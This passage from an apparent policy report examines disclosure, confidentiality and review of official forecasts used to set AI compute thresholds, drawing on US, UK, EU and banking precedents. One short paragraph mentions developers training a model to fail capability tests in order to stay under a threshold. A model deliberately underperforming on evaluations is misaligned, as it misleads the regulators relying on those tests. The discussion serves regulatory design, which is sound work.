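An observer can tell a lean from an unexpected change of pace by comparing the official forecast with others made on the same date, from the same data, by people with no stake in the duty. An unexpected change should throw off all the forecasts. If the official one differs from the rest in the direction that suits its author, a lean is more likely. It also helps to check whether the errors changed when the rule took effect or ended, and whether forecasts cluster just on the convenient side of the threshold,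 as the White House's did.

When an official AI forecast leans, an honest mistake is often a plausible explanation. An official who relied on METR's long-run trend in August 2025 would have forecast far too little progress, whether to spare developers a duty or simply from trust in the longest series. Comparison with private forecasts could show whether an agency is biased, if those forecasts don't share a source. Epoch AI's and Kumar and Manning's do, so a common error could make an honest agency look biased.

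An agency that forecasts once a year would need several years to build a record of its errors, but comparing its forecasts with outside ones provides a check right away. In January 1990, anyone could see the $37 billion gap between the OMB and CBO forecasts, 20 months before the end of the year they covered.

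## What should an official forecast disclose?

In January 1990, anyone could see why the White House and CBO deficit forecasts differed, because both offices had published the economic assumptions that explained most of the gap. The totals alone would have shown that at least one forecast was wrong, but not why. No AI law yet requires officials to publish the assumptions behind a threshold, but the United States and Britain both have general rules for government figures that partly require this kind of disclosure.

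### The Information Quality Act

In the Information Quality Act, a short passage in a US spending law of 2000, Congress told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write guidelines on the quality of the information that federal agencies give the public (*Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity*, 2002). It also told each agency to write its own version.

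The guidelines require "objectivity" in both presentation and substance. An agency must present information accurately, clearly, completely and without bias, and must produce it by sound methods. For statistical work, it must also identify its sources, data and models. The regulator who expected a fourfold fall in compute needs but published 6.3 as her forecast would fail the presentation requirement, even though her reasoning was sensible.

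A stricter standard applies to "influential" information, meaning information that an agency can reasonably expect to have a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private decisions. *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (Vought, 2019), a memo from OMB's then acting director, explains that information is influential in a policy decision if it is a principal basis for that decision, so that officials would have had difficulty reaching the same decision without it. A forecast behind a new compute threshold would normally qualify. An agency could try to avoid this standard by listing several reasons for the new threshold and claiming that it would have chosen the same number anyway. That claim would be hard to disprove when estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from threefold to sixtyfold.

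Influential analysis must be reproducible, which means that a qualified outsider using the same data and methods would get similar results. OMB thought the main benefit was letting the public see how much a result depended on the analyst's choices, and it ranked catching errors second. A reproducible forecast can still be wrong. The White House deficit forecasts of the 1980s could have met this standard, since anyone who put the same optimistic growth rate into the same model would have forecast the same deficit.

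The 2002 guidelines did not require agencies to test other assumptions themselves. In his memo, Vought went further and asked agencies to state the probabilities of their optimistic and pessimistic projections, including the best and worst cases. He also asked them to release their computer code where law and policy allow. When an agency has good reason to keep data private, it must still disclose its sources, methods and assumptions.

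The rules leave a large gap because they apply only to information that an agency "disseminates", and Vought's memo excludes material that stays inside the government. An agency that relies on an unpublished forecast may therefore have no obligations under the Act. OMB's definition of information also leaves out opinions that an agency clearly labels as someone's own, so a department might avoid the standard by publishing an adviser's forecast under the adviser's name.

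The guidelines are stronger on private research. In OMB's example, an agency bases a major regulation on five outside studies. Relying on them in its published proposal counts as disseminating them, so the agency must first check whether they are reproducible. If the Commerce Department cited Kumar and Manning's forecast as a main reason for a new threshold, it would first have to check whether the forecast is reproducible.

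As introduced, the *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would narrow the gap for unpublished material by having OMB update its guidelines within a year to cover influential information that agencies use to develop rules, as well as what they publish about those rules. The House passed the bill on 24 February 2026.

### Asking for a correction

Anyone affected by faulty information can ask the agency to correct it and appeal if the agency refuses. According to Vought, agencies often extended their own deadlines and took a year or more to reply. His memo set a limit of 120 days unless the requester agrees to wait longer, and told agencies to answer technical arguments point by point and assign appeals to different staff. NIST (2019), the federal standards agency that now houses the government's AI testing centre, committed to the limit. At the growth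 rate Kumar and Manning cite, the largest training run would grow by nearly two thirds in 120 days, so a correction might come after the disputed figure had stopped mattering.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that favours less regulation, complained in its *Petition for Rulemaking on Enforcement of the Information Quality Act* (2020) that two agencies had ignored the memo when handling its requests. It is also doubtful whether a court would enforce the Act.

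People may use the process to challenge the information behind a policy but not to debate the policy itself, according to OMB's *Information Quality Act of 2000*, a summary of twenty years of requests. A developer could therefore use it to dispute an agency's estimate of efficiency gains, but not to object that the agency had weighed a missed model four times as heavily as a needless inspection. If the agency had combined the estimate and the weighting into one number, nobody could tell which objections were allowed.

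### The "gold standard science" order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 May 2025. It requires more disclosure than the 2002 guidelines. Agencies must, as far as practicable, publish the data and models behind influential scientific information, including source code. Staff can't withhold a model by calling it part of internal deliberations unless the head of the agency agrees in writing. They must also document how uncertainty passes through a model to its result and be open about how likely their scenarios are.

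The order also discourages officials from relying on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions unless the law requires them or they are otherwise relevant. One of its examples is a fisheries agency that used a worst-case projection of the right whale population even though it thought the projection was very likely wrong. An appeals court overturned the agency's opinion.

For AI thresholds, this instruction rightly rules out hiding a safety margin in a forecast. But it also causes a problem, because a capability threshold may exist to guard against an unlikely disaster, and a regulator who ignored unlikely scenarios would have no reason to set one. The exception for pertinent assumptions gives the regulator some room to consider such scenarios, so the outcome would depend on who decides which assumptions are pertinent.

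The White House science office, OSTP (2025), followed with guidance that sets out nine tenets. Under the guidance, research reports should include measures of uncertainty such as error margins or sensitivity analyses, which show how a result changes when an assumption does. Researchers, reviewers and officials must disclose financial, personal and institutional interests. Agencies should also discourage extrapolations "well beyond the data's scope", especially in regulation. A forecast for 2028 built on models released from 2017 to 2023 is such an extrapolation. Depending on how strictly the guidance is read, it would bar most AI forecasts from rulemaking or none of them.

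### Who polices the order

Each agency head must choose a "senior appointee" to run the process for alleged violations. The order defines this as a presidential or other political appointee, not a career civil servant. The appointee may consult scientists but doesn't have to, and can have scientific information corrected and refer staff for discipline. This process is normally the only way to deal with a violation.

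Many scientists objected to the order at once, and thousands signed an open letter against it (Tollefson and Garisto, 2025, *Trump’s call for ‘gold standard science’ prompts outcry*). The American Institute of Physics described similar concerns from professors David Michaels and Wendy Wagner, who wrote in *Science* about the power the order gives political appointees. *Letter to President Trump Re Restoring Gold Standard Science*, published by the office of Rep. Tonko, a Democrat, warned that appointees could "correct" scientific work on their own authority.

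A year later, Gehrke and Pacenza (2026), in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression*, collected examples. They work for a group that monitors federal environmental websites and strongly opposes the administration's changes. In June 2025 the government stopped running climate.gov and cited the order on the page that replaced it, but did not explain which part of the order the site had violated. They write that the Environmental Protection Agency invoked the gold standard when it reworked its assessment of formaldehyde, while arguing that its new calculation needed no peer review. Graham (2026), in *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*, reported that the agency had replaced its formerly independent research office with a unit inside the Administrator's office.

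Under the order, agencies updating their integrity policies should allow for dissenting views and protect employees from attempts to stop them raising alternatives. Its disclosure rules are good, and an AI regulator could copy most of them, but an appointee who answers to the President can enforce them selectively. Suppose one official forecasts fast AI progress and another forecasts slow progress, both from short data series. An appointee whose government wants a higher threshold could call the first forecast speculative and accept the second, and both decisions would comply with the order. The order applies to national security work only as far as the agency head chooses, which could exempt forecasts behind export thresholds, and it gives outsiders no right to enforce it.

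### Britain's statistics code

In Britain, career statisticians make the equivalent decisions. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which is independent of ministers, publishes the Code of Practice for Statistics (third edition, 2025). The Code's principles are trustworthiness, quality and value. A department's senior statistician decides on the methods, content and timing of a release, and producers announce release dates in advance so that a minister can't delay an awkward figure. Producers must also explain their methods and limitations and account for revisions.

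The code applies to official statistics, a legal category that leaves out many government forecasts. A department could publish a forecast of AI models without following the code, although it could adopt it voluntarily. The third edition adds standards for how government uses figures in public, whatever their category. If a minister told Parliament that 165 models would exceed a threshold by 2028, the public should be able to find the figure, its source and its limits. The regulator enforces this mainly through public letters, which can embarrass a department but carry no fine.

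The same office has separate guidance on models, from simple statistical ones to machine learning. It drew on the failure of the 2020 school grading algorithm, which the government abandoned after students protested at their results. The guidance asks a team to explain why it needs a model, who is accountable for it, how the team tested it and where it should not be used. Stating where a model should not be used matters for AI forecasts. Kumar and Manning's method gives a total for planning, and a regulator who used it to decide whether a particular company would cross a threshold would be misusing it.

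### What each way of stating uncertainty hides

A range such as 103 to 306 models with 90% probability is short and easy to check later, but it doesn't show which values are most likely. Kumar and Manning's median is 165, but a reader given only the range might plan for its midpoint, about 205, which is 40 too many. The 90% figure also holds only if the forecasting model is roughly right. If developers stopped dividing compute among large and small models as they did before 2024, the true number could fall outside the range far more often than one time in ten.

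A fan chart shows the forecast range for each future date as shaded bands that widen with time. The Bank of England introduced one for inflation in 1996. Its bands covered 90% of the outcomes that the Bank thought possible and left out the other 10%, which included the worst cases. The chart also shows each date's range separately, so a reader can't tell whether a high value next year makes a high value in three years more likely, which a regulator hiring staff would want to know. In a 2024 review for the Bank, Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, recommended dropping the charts.

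Forecasters also set the width of a fan chart in different ways. The Bank used its committee's judgment, whereas Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility uses the errors of past official forecasts, which are harder to skew in a convenient direction. AI forecasters don't yet have a long enough record to use this method.

Scenarios, such as Epoch AI's three, show how much a forecast depends on a few assumptions. They usually have no probabilities, so many readers will treat the middle one as the forecast and the outer two as equally likely, which the author may not have meant. Another mistake is to present an extreme scenario as the expected one, as the 2025 order says agencies did with a high-warming climate scenario.

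Words convey probability less precisely than numbers. The UN's climate panel uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, and British intelligence analysts use it for 55% to 75%. An official who writes that a model is likely to cross a capability threshold could mean 60%, while a reader takes it to mean 80%.

A compute or capability forecast should probably give a median and a wide range, with a few extra percentiles to show whether the uncertainty is greater above or below the median. Scenarios can cover breaks in the pattern that the range leaves out. An official who can't defend any probability should publish only scenarios and say that they are not a forecast.

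### A disclosure list

A forecast that might be used to change an AI threshold should include the following items, most of which have a precedent in the American or British rules.

- The question and the date. The forecast should name the quantity, the deadline, the day the authors finished it and whose count will settle it.
- Definitions. Readers need to know whether training compute includes reinforcement learning, and whether a refined version counts as a new model.
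- The data, with gaps marked. Each figure should carry a label showing whether the developer disclosed it, someone calculated it or someone inferred it from test scores.
- The code, in the version that produced the published numbers.
- The assumptions, with the effect of changing each one. The agency should do this work itself, since it takes its staff an hour and an outsider perhaps weeks.
- A median and a range with a stated probability, or scenarios labelled as such.
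- Dissent. If a colleague or another department reached a different number, the forecast should give that number and the reason.
- Changes since the last edition, split into new data, new methods and corrected mistakes, with the old edition still online.
- The interests of the authors and of whoever supplied the data. In 2001 this would have told Congress about Unisys's place in the coalition behind the Itanium forecast.
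- The decision it feeds, with any safety margin stated apart from the forecast.

Disclosure has drawbacks. OMB accepted in 2002 that better information costs money and told agencies to weigh the cost against the benefit. Companies that know the formula can also work out which figure to overstate. And if the duty applies only to published forecasts, a long list of required disclosures gives a cautious official a reason not to publish one. This last problem is serious, so the duty should apply to threshold decisions instead. An official who moves a threshold should have to publish the forecast behind it with the required disclosures, or state that there was no forecast and explain how they chose the number.

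### One forecast against the list

Kumar and Manning's April 2025 forecast is a fair test because it addresses the question a regulator would ask. It does well on the question and the date, specifying two thresholds and a deadline at the end of 2028. It also gives a median and a 90% range. Kumar and Manning warn that governments may move the thresholds.

The forecast's definitions fit the law less well, because it counts models worldwide rather than the models offered in Europe or the companies that have duties under the law. It also relies on Epoch AI's public database, where many compute figures are uncertain. If they are still that uncertain in 2028, people could reasonably disagree about whether the forecast came true. A regulator that adopted the forecast would need a rule for counting models with undisclosed compute.

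The central growth rate is easy to reproduce from the published weights, but rerunning the simulation that converts growth into numbers of models requires the code. Under the 2019 memo, a federal agency relying on the forecast would normally have to release that code.

The paper also reports results under weightings other than its own. Equal weights would give growth of about 4.9 times a year instead of 4.1, and about 1.6 times as much compute after three years. Few official documents in the export control record gave readers enough information to make that calculation.

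A second edition would show why it helps to explain changes. If it updated only the estimate of growth in the world's AI computing power, the blended rate would rise to 4.5 with Epoch AI's latest figure or 5.3 with Stanford HAI's. After three years, the higher rate would mean about twice as much compute as the original forecast assumed. If a regulator published only the new total, companies couldn't tell whether AI had sped up or the agency had switched to another source.

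Other disclosure items hardly apply to two private researchers, who had no earlier edition to explain and no decision to justify. A government that adopted their numbers would have to disclose its own dissenters, the funding behind both the forecast and the database, and the threshold or staffing plan that depended on the numbers.

An official report on past trends can also be used as a forecast. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. This estimate describes past tests, so it needs no deadline or probability. But anyone can extend the trend, and at that pace the length would grow about 2.8 times in a year. If a minister used that figure to set a capability threshold, the minister could attribute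 it to the institute even though the institute had never forecast it. Under the list, the minister's department would have to publish the extension as its own forecast, with a range and a named author.

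## What may be kept secret, and from whom?

The disclosure list calls for officials to publish the data, code and assumptions behind a forecast, but they may not have the right to publish all of it. AI developers treat the size of their training runs as a trade secret, and intelligence agencies classify their estimates of what foreign laboratories can do. English judges have ruled on confidential models in two cases about drugs. A regulator may also fear that companies will use a published method to stay just under a threshold. American bank regulators have argued for years about such gaming.

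### A spreadsheet that the company could not run

The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England and Wales on which drugs are worth their price. An academic team builds a model that uses short clinical trials to project a drug's long-run cost for each extra year of healthy life. NICE doesn't normally recommend a drug if that cost is above about £30,000, so its recommendation can depend on the projection.

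NICE recommended a group of Alzheimer's drugs only for patients with moderately severe disease. Eisai, which had the British licence for one of them, asked for the model behind the recommendation. NICE offered a read-only copy of the spreadsheet, so Eisai could not change an assumption to see how much the result changed. Eisai sued, and the Court of Appeal ruled in its favour in May 2008.

According to the Law Gazette's *Employment* digest, NICE argued that the read-only copy was enough, that the model was confidential, and that a working copy would lead to more comments and delay. The judges answered that testing a model thoroughly requires a working copy. NICE used one for its own checks and required one from any company that submitted a rival model.

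The confidentiality argument failed on the facts. The government had commissioned the model from a university, and the contract protected the university's business affairs but not the model. The read-only copy already contained all the relevant information, so a working copy would not have exposed more secrets. NICE had also not pressed the university for permission to release it.

The judges accepted that the extra work of releasing the model might add two or three months, but the process was already long. Lord Justice Richards, quoted in the case summary *Eisai Ltd, Regina (on the Application of) v National Institute for Health*, wrote that courts should be "very slow" to let such administrative concerns outweigh fairness. PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling* reports that the court gave Eisai and NICE's other consultees 42 days to examine the model and respond. At the growth rate Kumar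 and Manning cite, the largest AI training run would grow by about a fifth in that time, so an agency setting a threshold could accept such a delay.

The ruling has limits. Richards stressed that fairness depends on context, and NICE had already accepted that its work called for exceptional openness. In 2009 the same court distinguished the case in a dispute over airline charges at Gatwick airport. Britain also has no compute threshold for AI, and officials in other countries can use the reasoning but are not bound by it.

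### Data that belongs to someone else

A forecast built on developers' training figures would be harder to disclose than Eisai's spreadsheet, because the government would not own the data. The High Court dealt with that problem in *Servier Laboratories Ltd, R (on the application of) v National Institute* (2009). Servier sold an osteoporosis drug that NICE had recommended only for a limited group of patients. NICE's model relied on unpublished equations for fracture risk, which belonged to the medical researcher Professor John Kanis. He had supplied them to Sheffield University's modelling team on condition that they stayed secret.

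NICE therefore refused to release the model in any form. Even the committee that made the recommendation had not seen it. Hiding the equations in a read-only copy would not have kept them secret, because a reader could have calculated them from the results in the other cells.

Mr Justice Holman agreed that NICE could not simply break its promise of secrecy, because nobody would trust it with confidential data again. But he held that it should normally avoid making such promises. It could make one only if the material was important enough and it had tried hard to get permission to disclose it. The promise had to be as narrow as possible, and NICE had to keep taking reasonable steps to get permission afterwards.

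Servier won on this point because NICE had not done so. Kanis had offered to meet NICE's chief executive to discuss terms, but the chief executive sent letters and never arranged a meeting. Kanis told the court he was willing to let named people at each consulted organisation see the data if they signed confidentiality undertakings.

An AI regulator could copy Holman's test by asking each developer which figures really need protection, for how long and from whom, and recording the answers. A developer that refuses to publish an exact figure might accept a rounded one. The regulator would also have an advantage over NICE, which had no power to compel disclosure and feared losing its sources. Developers cannot threaten to withhold everything in the EU, which already requires them to notify the Commission of their largest models. Private forecasters such as Epoch AI cannot compel disclosure,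 so they would have to keep their promises of confidentiality or lose their data.

### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

Few official projections come closer to a forecast-based trigger than the Federal Reserve's stress test. Each year the American central bank estimates how much large banks would lose in an imaginary recession. In the 2026 test, unemployment rises to 10% and house prices fall by about 30%. The Federal Reserve (2026) warned that the scenarios are not forecasts. The projected losses still have legal force, and since 2020 they have determined the size of each bank's stress capital buffer, an extra cushion of shareholders' money. For example, if a bank's capital would fall from 12% of its risk-weighted assets to 9.5%, and it plans to pay out 0.5% in dividends over the year, its buffer is 3%.

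The Fed published its scenarios, results and some information about its models, but not the models in full. In a 2025 speech, Governor Michael Barr compared publishing the full models to "handing out" the test in advance, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*.

On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would propose opening its stress-test models to public comment. Banks and business groups announced a lawsuit over the tests the next day, according to a Senate Banking Committee document. They mainly objected that the Fed was setting legal requirements with models and scenarios that the public had never been able to comment on. Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, was disappointed that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", as FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing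 Framework* reports.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish full documentation of its stress test models every year and to invite comments on the scenarios and on any material change to the models (*Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models*, 2025). It released the documentation for the 2026 models with the proposal. The board adopted the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). The final rules are largely the same as the proposals and set the models for the 2027 test, according to a Brazilian news report, TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. From 2028 the Fed will average each bank's two latest results, and it expects the changes together to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements.

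### The case for and against publishing the models

Supporters of publication start with how the tests affect banks. Volkova's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* quotes Bowman's complaint that the tests had limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and no meaningful appeals process. A bank whose capital buffer rose could not tell whether its loans had become riskier or the Fed had changed an equation. The Fed also argued that banks can plan better and lend more when they understand their requirements.

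Barr cast the only vote against both the proposal and the final rules. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, explains how banks could game the test. A bank could compare the published model with its own estimates, find assets that the Fed's model treats as safer than they are, and buy more of them. It could also take out temporary hedges that reduce its losses in the test but that it couldn't maintain in a real crisis. If many banks did the same, they would end up holding the same underestimated risks.

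Barr also expected public comment to push capital requirements down, because banks would object to anything that made the test harsher but not to anything that made it too mild. By his account, the proposed changes to three of the models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected a change to its revenue model to offset most of this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new model would rely on the banking industry's own estimates.

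Barr wrote that the proposal acknowledged gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much. He gave no estimate either, and neither did anyone else in the dispute. The evidence on his other worries is mixed. Trade associations sent detailed letters, including one from SIFMA (2026) and its allies. But the final rules changed little from the proposals, so at least in the first round the letters did not loosen the framework much.

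Barr had better evidence that public comment would slow the Fed down. In February 2026 the board kept banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could correct its models in light of the comments. Barr dissented and called those buffers outdated in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026). The change may cause this delay only once, but a year's freeze would do more harm to an AI threshold than to bank buffers, because the threshold goes out of date faster.

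### What companies could game in an AI forecast

A developer that wants to keep a training run under 10^25 FLOP needs to know only the threshold, which must be public so that companies can obey it. Keeping the forecast secret would not stop that developer, but it might stop a company from working out which figure to exaggerate to move the forecast in its favour.

Suppose five developers tell a regulator that their largest runs next year will use 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and the regulator bases its threshold on the average, 3 × 10^27. If the last developer claims 15 × 10^27 instead, the average rises to 5 × 10^27, but the median stays at 3 × 10^27. A regulator can therefore publish its formula if no single company can change the result much. It can also collect the figures before it announces any change to the formula, and penalise false reports.

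The case for secrecy is much stronger for capability tests. A developer that had the questions could train its model on them, or train it to fail them to avoid a capability threshold. An agency can keep the questions secret and still publish the number of questions, the kind of skill they test, and the past scores behind its forecast.

### Ways to publish part of a forecast

Suppose six developers have told a regulator in confidence that their largest planned runs will use 6, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 × 10^27 FLOP. The regulator can publish useful information in several ways without revealing the list.

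The agency could publish only the total compute that developers reported, 1.5 × 10^28 operations. Outsiders could then check how the agency got from the total to its forecast, and compare the total with the computing power that chip makers have sold. They could not tell whether a developer had lied or left out a run. A total can also reveal individual companies' figures when few contribute. With only two developers, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. If the agency updated the total only to add a seventh developer, anyone could work out that developer's figure by subtracting the old total from the new one.

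A frontier-relative threshold has the same weakness. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest run, a published figure of 6 × 10^26 would reveal a run of 6 × 10^27. Rounding the threshold to the nearest power of ten, here 10^27, would let outsiders infer only that the largest run was between about 3 × 10^27 and 3 × 10^28, but it could also make the threshold up to about three times too high or too low.

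The regulator could also let cleared reviewers see everything, as Kanis proposed. They could rerun the forecast with the real figures and report whether they got the same result. Outsiders could check who the reviewers were, what the agency asked them and how it replied to their criticisms, but would have to trust them about the numbers. In a drug case the reviewers can come from the affected companies, but in AI that would let rivals read each other's plans, and engineers would still remember the figures after signing a confidentiality undertaking.

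Synthetic data is an invented dataset with the same general patterns as the real one. If the regulator published it with the code, an outsider could find a faulty formula or change an assumption, which is what Eisai wanted to do. The outsider could not confirm the official result without the real figures. Six entries are also too few to imitate well, because a close copy would reveal them and a loose one would produce different results. The method would work better for a record of several hundred past models.

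An agency can partly fix this by running an outsider's altered code on the real data and returning only the answer, as the US Census Bureau has done for researchers. It would have to limit the number of requests, since someone with enough answers could work out the data from them, as in the Servier case.

Intelligence material usually goes in a secret annex to a public summary. Both the old export-control law and the Pentagon committee's mandate allow such an annex. Outsiders can check whether the public reasoning makes sense and, later, whether the forecast came true. Only people with clearance, such as some legislators and their auditors, can check whether the annex supports the summary.

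Officials could move a weak assumption into the annex, where it might escape public criticism, as the Itanium forecast might have. An agency should therefore publish its median, range and assumed growth rate, and keep only the sources secret. If classified evidence changes the result, the agency can say by how much, for example that the evidence raised the median by half.

Publishing forecasts after a delay lets outsiders check everything, but too late to influence the decision. The Federal Reserve does this with its staff's economic forecasts, which it publishes after about five years. AI figures could come out sooner because they lose commercial value quickly. If the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year, today's largest would be about a twentieth the size of the largest two years from now. Developers might still object, because rivals could compare a model's compute with its test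 scores to see how efficiently it was trained.

### What to publish about reported training compute

Handling the training figures that developers report would take several methods together. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets in what companies submit, but the Commission could still publish how many models fall between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, between 10^26 and 10^27, and above 10^27. Kumar and Manning forecast counts of this kind, so anyone could compare their range with an official number instead of an estimate from test scores. A tenfold band would reveal little about any one model's training compute, even if the public could guess which model it was.

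The Commission could publish the forecasting code immediately, with a synthetic version of the older data, and release the individual figures after two years. Until then, outsiders could not detect that a developer had reported a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP as 9 × 10^25, so cleared reviewers would have to compare the reports with the developers' own records.

Estimates of training runs in other countries that developers have not reported are a better fit for a secret annex. If the estimates come from intelligence sources, the Commission could include them in the totals as a separate line, so that readers could subtract them and see how much of the forecast depended on secret evidence.

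## Who should check the method before a forecast is used?

Cleared reviewers can rerun a confidential forecast, but somebody has to choose them, tell them what to examine and decide what happens if they object. American agencies send important scientific work to outside experts and can reject their advice. British departments check their own models, under guidance prompted by a failed rail competition. Britain and the euro countries also give some forecasts to bodies that ministers can't instruct. The evidence is strongest for this last arrangement, although it comes from budget forecasts rather than technology forecasts.

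### Peer review in American agencies

The Office of Management and Budget's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005) requires specialists to review influential scientific information before an agency publishes it. The bulletin uses the test of influence from the 2002 guidelines, so a forecast behind a new compute threshold would normally qualify. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review*, OMB first proposed much wider rules, covering studies that any regulator, from local to international, might use. The final version lets agencies decide how to review most influential work, and letters from a few experts can be enough.

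Stricter rules apply to a "highly influential" assessment, meaning one that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year, or that is novel, controversial, precedent-setting or of significant interest to several agencies. A forecast of how many AI models will cross a legal threshold would probably count as novel, whatever its financial impact. The agency would then have to give reviewers enough information to understand its data, methods and assumptions. It would have to publish the reviewers' names and credentials, their instructions and their report, but could leave out who made which comment. It would also have to reply to the reviewers in writing, explaining where it disagreed and what it would change.

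Agencies must check reviewers for conflicts of interest, including investments in the regulated companies, consulting work for them, and dependence on the agency for contracts. A research grant won in open competition doesn't usually disqualify a reviewer. For highly influential work, an agency normally can't use its own scientists and should avoid using the same outside reviewers repeatedly. OMB accepted that some conflicts are unavoidable when expertise is scarce, and asked agencies to consider disclosing them. That exception could become the norm for AI, where many of the best-informed people work for developers or own shares in them.

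Reviewers judge the science and leave policy decisions, such as how much caution to build in, to the agency. They could therefore challenge a regulator's median forecast but not the safety margin she adds to it, so she should give them the two figures separately.

The agency chooses the reviewers, unless it has an outside organisation do so, and it can ignore their advice. The agency's head can also waive the review for a compelling reason, and nobody can sue over a breach. The rules exempt national security information when a review would interfere with secrecy or speed, which might cover a forecast behind AI export controls. They also exempt budget information, so the White House's deficit forecasts of the 1980s would have been exempt. The rules don't cover unpublished forecasts either.

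AI forecasts need both peer review and an audit, because a sound statistical method can still rest on false reports of planned training runs. Peer review alone would have caught only part of the problem with the 2001 Itanium forecast. Reviewers could have asked for evidence that ten companies would build 32-processor servers, but an auditor would have had to contact the companies to find out that only one was doing so.

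### Checks inside British departments

On 3 October 2012, the British government cancelled a competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line after finding serious technical flaws in the process (Laidlaw, *The Laidlaw Inquiry*). Bidders had to offer a loan to protect the government if the winner ran into financial trouble, and the transport department used a model to calculate how large it should be. The accountancy body ICAEW's summary of the findings lists errors that made the loans far too small to meet the department's own target for default risk. In *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012), the National Audit Office blamed unclear responsibilities, weak governance and inadequate checks. Out-Law put the cost of repaying the four bidders' expenses at an estimated £40 million.

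HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013), led by Nicholas Macpherson, then the Treasury's top official, recommended that each model have a single named owner throughout its life. The owner, who need not be a modeller, signs to certify that the checks were appropriate, that users understand the main assumptions and limits, and that they are using the results properly. If the owner does not sign, the department should not use the model until someone fixes the problem. A model that is sound for one purpose must be confirmed again before it is used for another.

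The review led to guidance called the Aqua Book in 2015. The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), divides responsibility among four roles, with one accountable person in each:

- The commissioner asks for the analysis and accepts it as fit for the purpose.
- The analyst designs it, carries it out and does the first checks.
- The assurer reviews those checks, adds others and reports errors.
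- The approver examines the evidence from both and decides whether the work can go ahead.

In a small project one person may hold several roles, but never those of analyst and assurer.

The amount of checking depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do, so analysts should consider how new and complex the method is, how heavily the decision depends on it, and how much it affects the public. On these criteria, a forecast behind an AI threshold would need the most demanding checks, including review from outside the department. Analysis can also carry a "sunset date", after which nobody should use it. A forecast finished in June 2026 with a twelve-month limit would expire in June 2027, but a California law that relied on it could not normally take effect until January 2028.

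Departments have often fallen short of these standards. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) counted 962 models that 17 departments considered critical to their business. It sampled 75 models from four departments and found no public information about 45 of them. None of the 75 models was itself public, and departments had published details of the uncertainty for only four of them.

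Guidance already called for independent review, but in their case studies the auditors often found that the second reviewer worked in the same team as the modeller. In one department they found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two forecasting models. The modelling teams had reviewed both calculations and missed the errors, which the department corrected before publishing its accounts. Officials told the auditors that the people who commission models sometimes allow too little time and money for proper checks. No single body was responsible for improving standards across government.

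Some departments did better. The tax authority had a team that independently reviewed a sample of its most important models each year, and the business department hired the Government Actuary's Department to audit a model of losses on its pandemic loans. In-house checking is quick and can catch a wrong formula or an outdated file. It's less likely to catch an assumption that suits the minister, because the analyst, assurer and approver may all work for that minister. The public may not find out about the model either. Departments should list their critical models every year, but they can leave one out for commercial reasons, because the policy is still being developed, or because people might change their behaviour if they knew. A model of AI thresholds could be left out on all three grounds.

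### Forecasts that ministers do not control

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), rather than ministers, forecasts the economy and the public finances, normally twice a year. The government created it in 2010, and an act of 2011 gave it a permanent legal basis. Before that, the Treasury made the official forecasts, which Frankel found too optimistic. The Chancellor of the Exchequer appoints the OBR's three leading members, but a committee of Parliament can veto their appointment or dismissal. The government can reject a forecast if it explains why to Parliament.

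UK law gives the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) access to the government information it reasonably needs. It also stops the OBR from assessing policies that the government hasn't adopted, so ministers choose the policy and forecasters estimate its effects. An AI forecaster could similarly leave the choice to officials, but it would need more freedom than the OBR has, because it would estimate how many models each possible threshold would cover before officials chose one.

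The euro countries allow a weaker form of independence. Under EU Regulation 473/2013, each government must base its yearly draft budget on economic forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed. The body needs a basis in national law, freedom from instructions, the right to speak publicly, members chosen for their competence, and enough money and information. For its forecast of the budget itself, the government only has to state whether such a body produced or endorsed it. A government can therefore use an independent estimate of economic growth and still make optimistic assumptions about tax receipts. A similar rule for AI might require an independent forecast of compute growth but let officials make their own estimate of how many companies will train large models.

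In 2018, Italy's Parliamentary Budget Office declined to endorse the government's forecast of 1.5% growth for 2019. The office had no power to change the forecast, but by refusing, it warned the European Commission, lenders and voters that the number was doubtful. The government at first kept the number, and the Commission soon rejected the draft budget, mainly because of its spending plans. By December the government had lowered its forecast to 1%, and the economy grew by less than that in 2019.

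The table shows how the arrangements differ, including what happens when the checker disagrees.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | What the public sees | If the checker disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US peer review, stricter rules | The agency, or an organisation it hires | Names, instructions, report and reply | The agency can go ahead after replying |
| UK checks inside departments | The department | Often nothing | The department's own approver decides |
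| UK OBR | The Chancellor, subject to a veto in Parliament | The whole forecast | The OBR publishes its own number |
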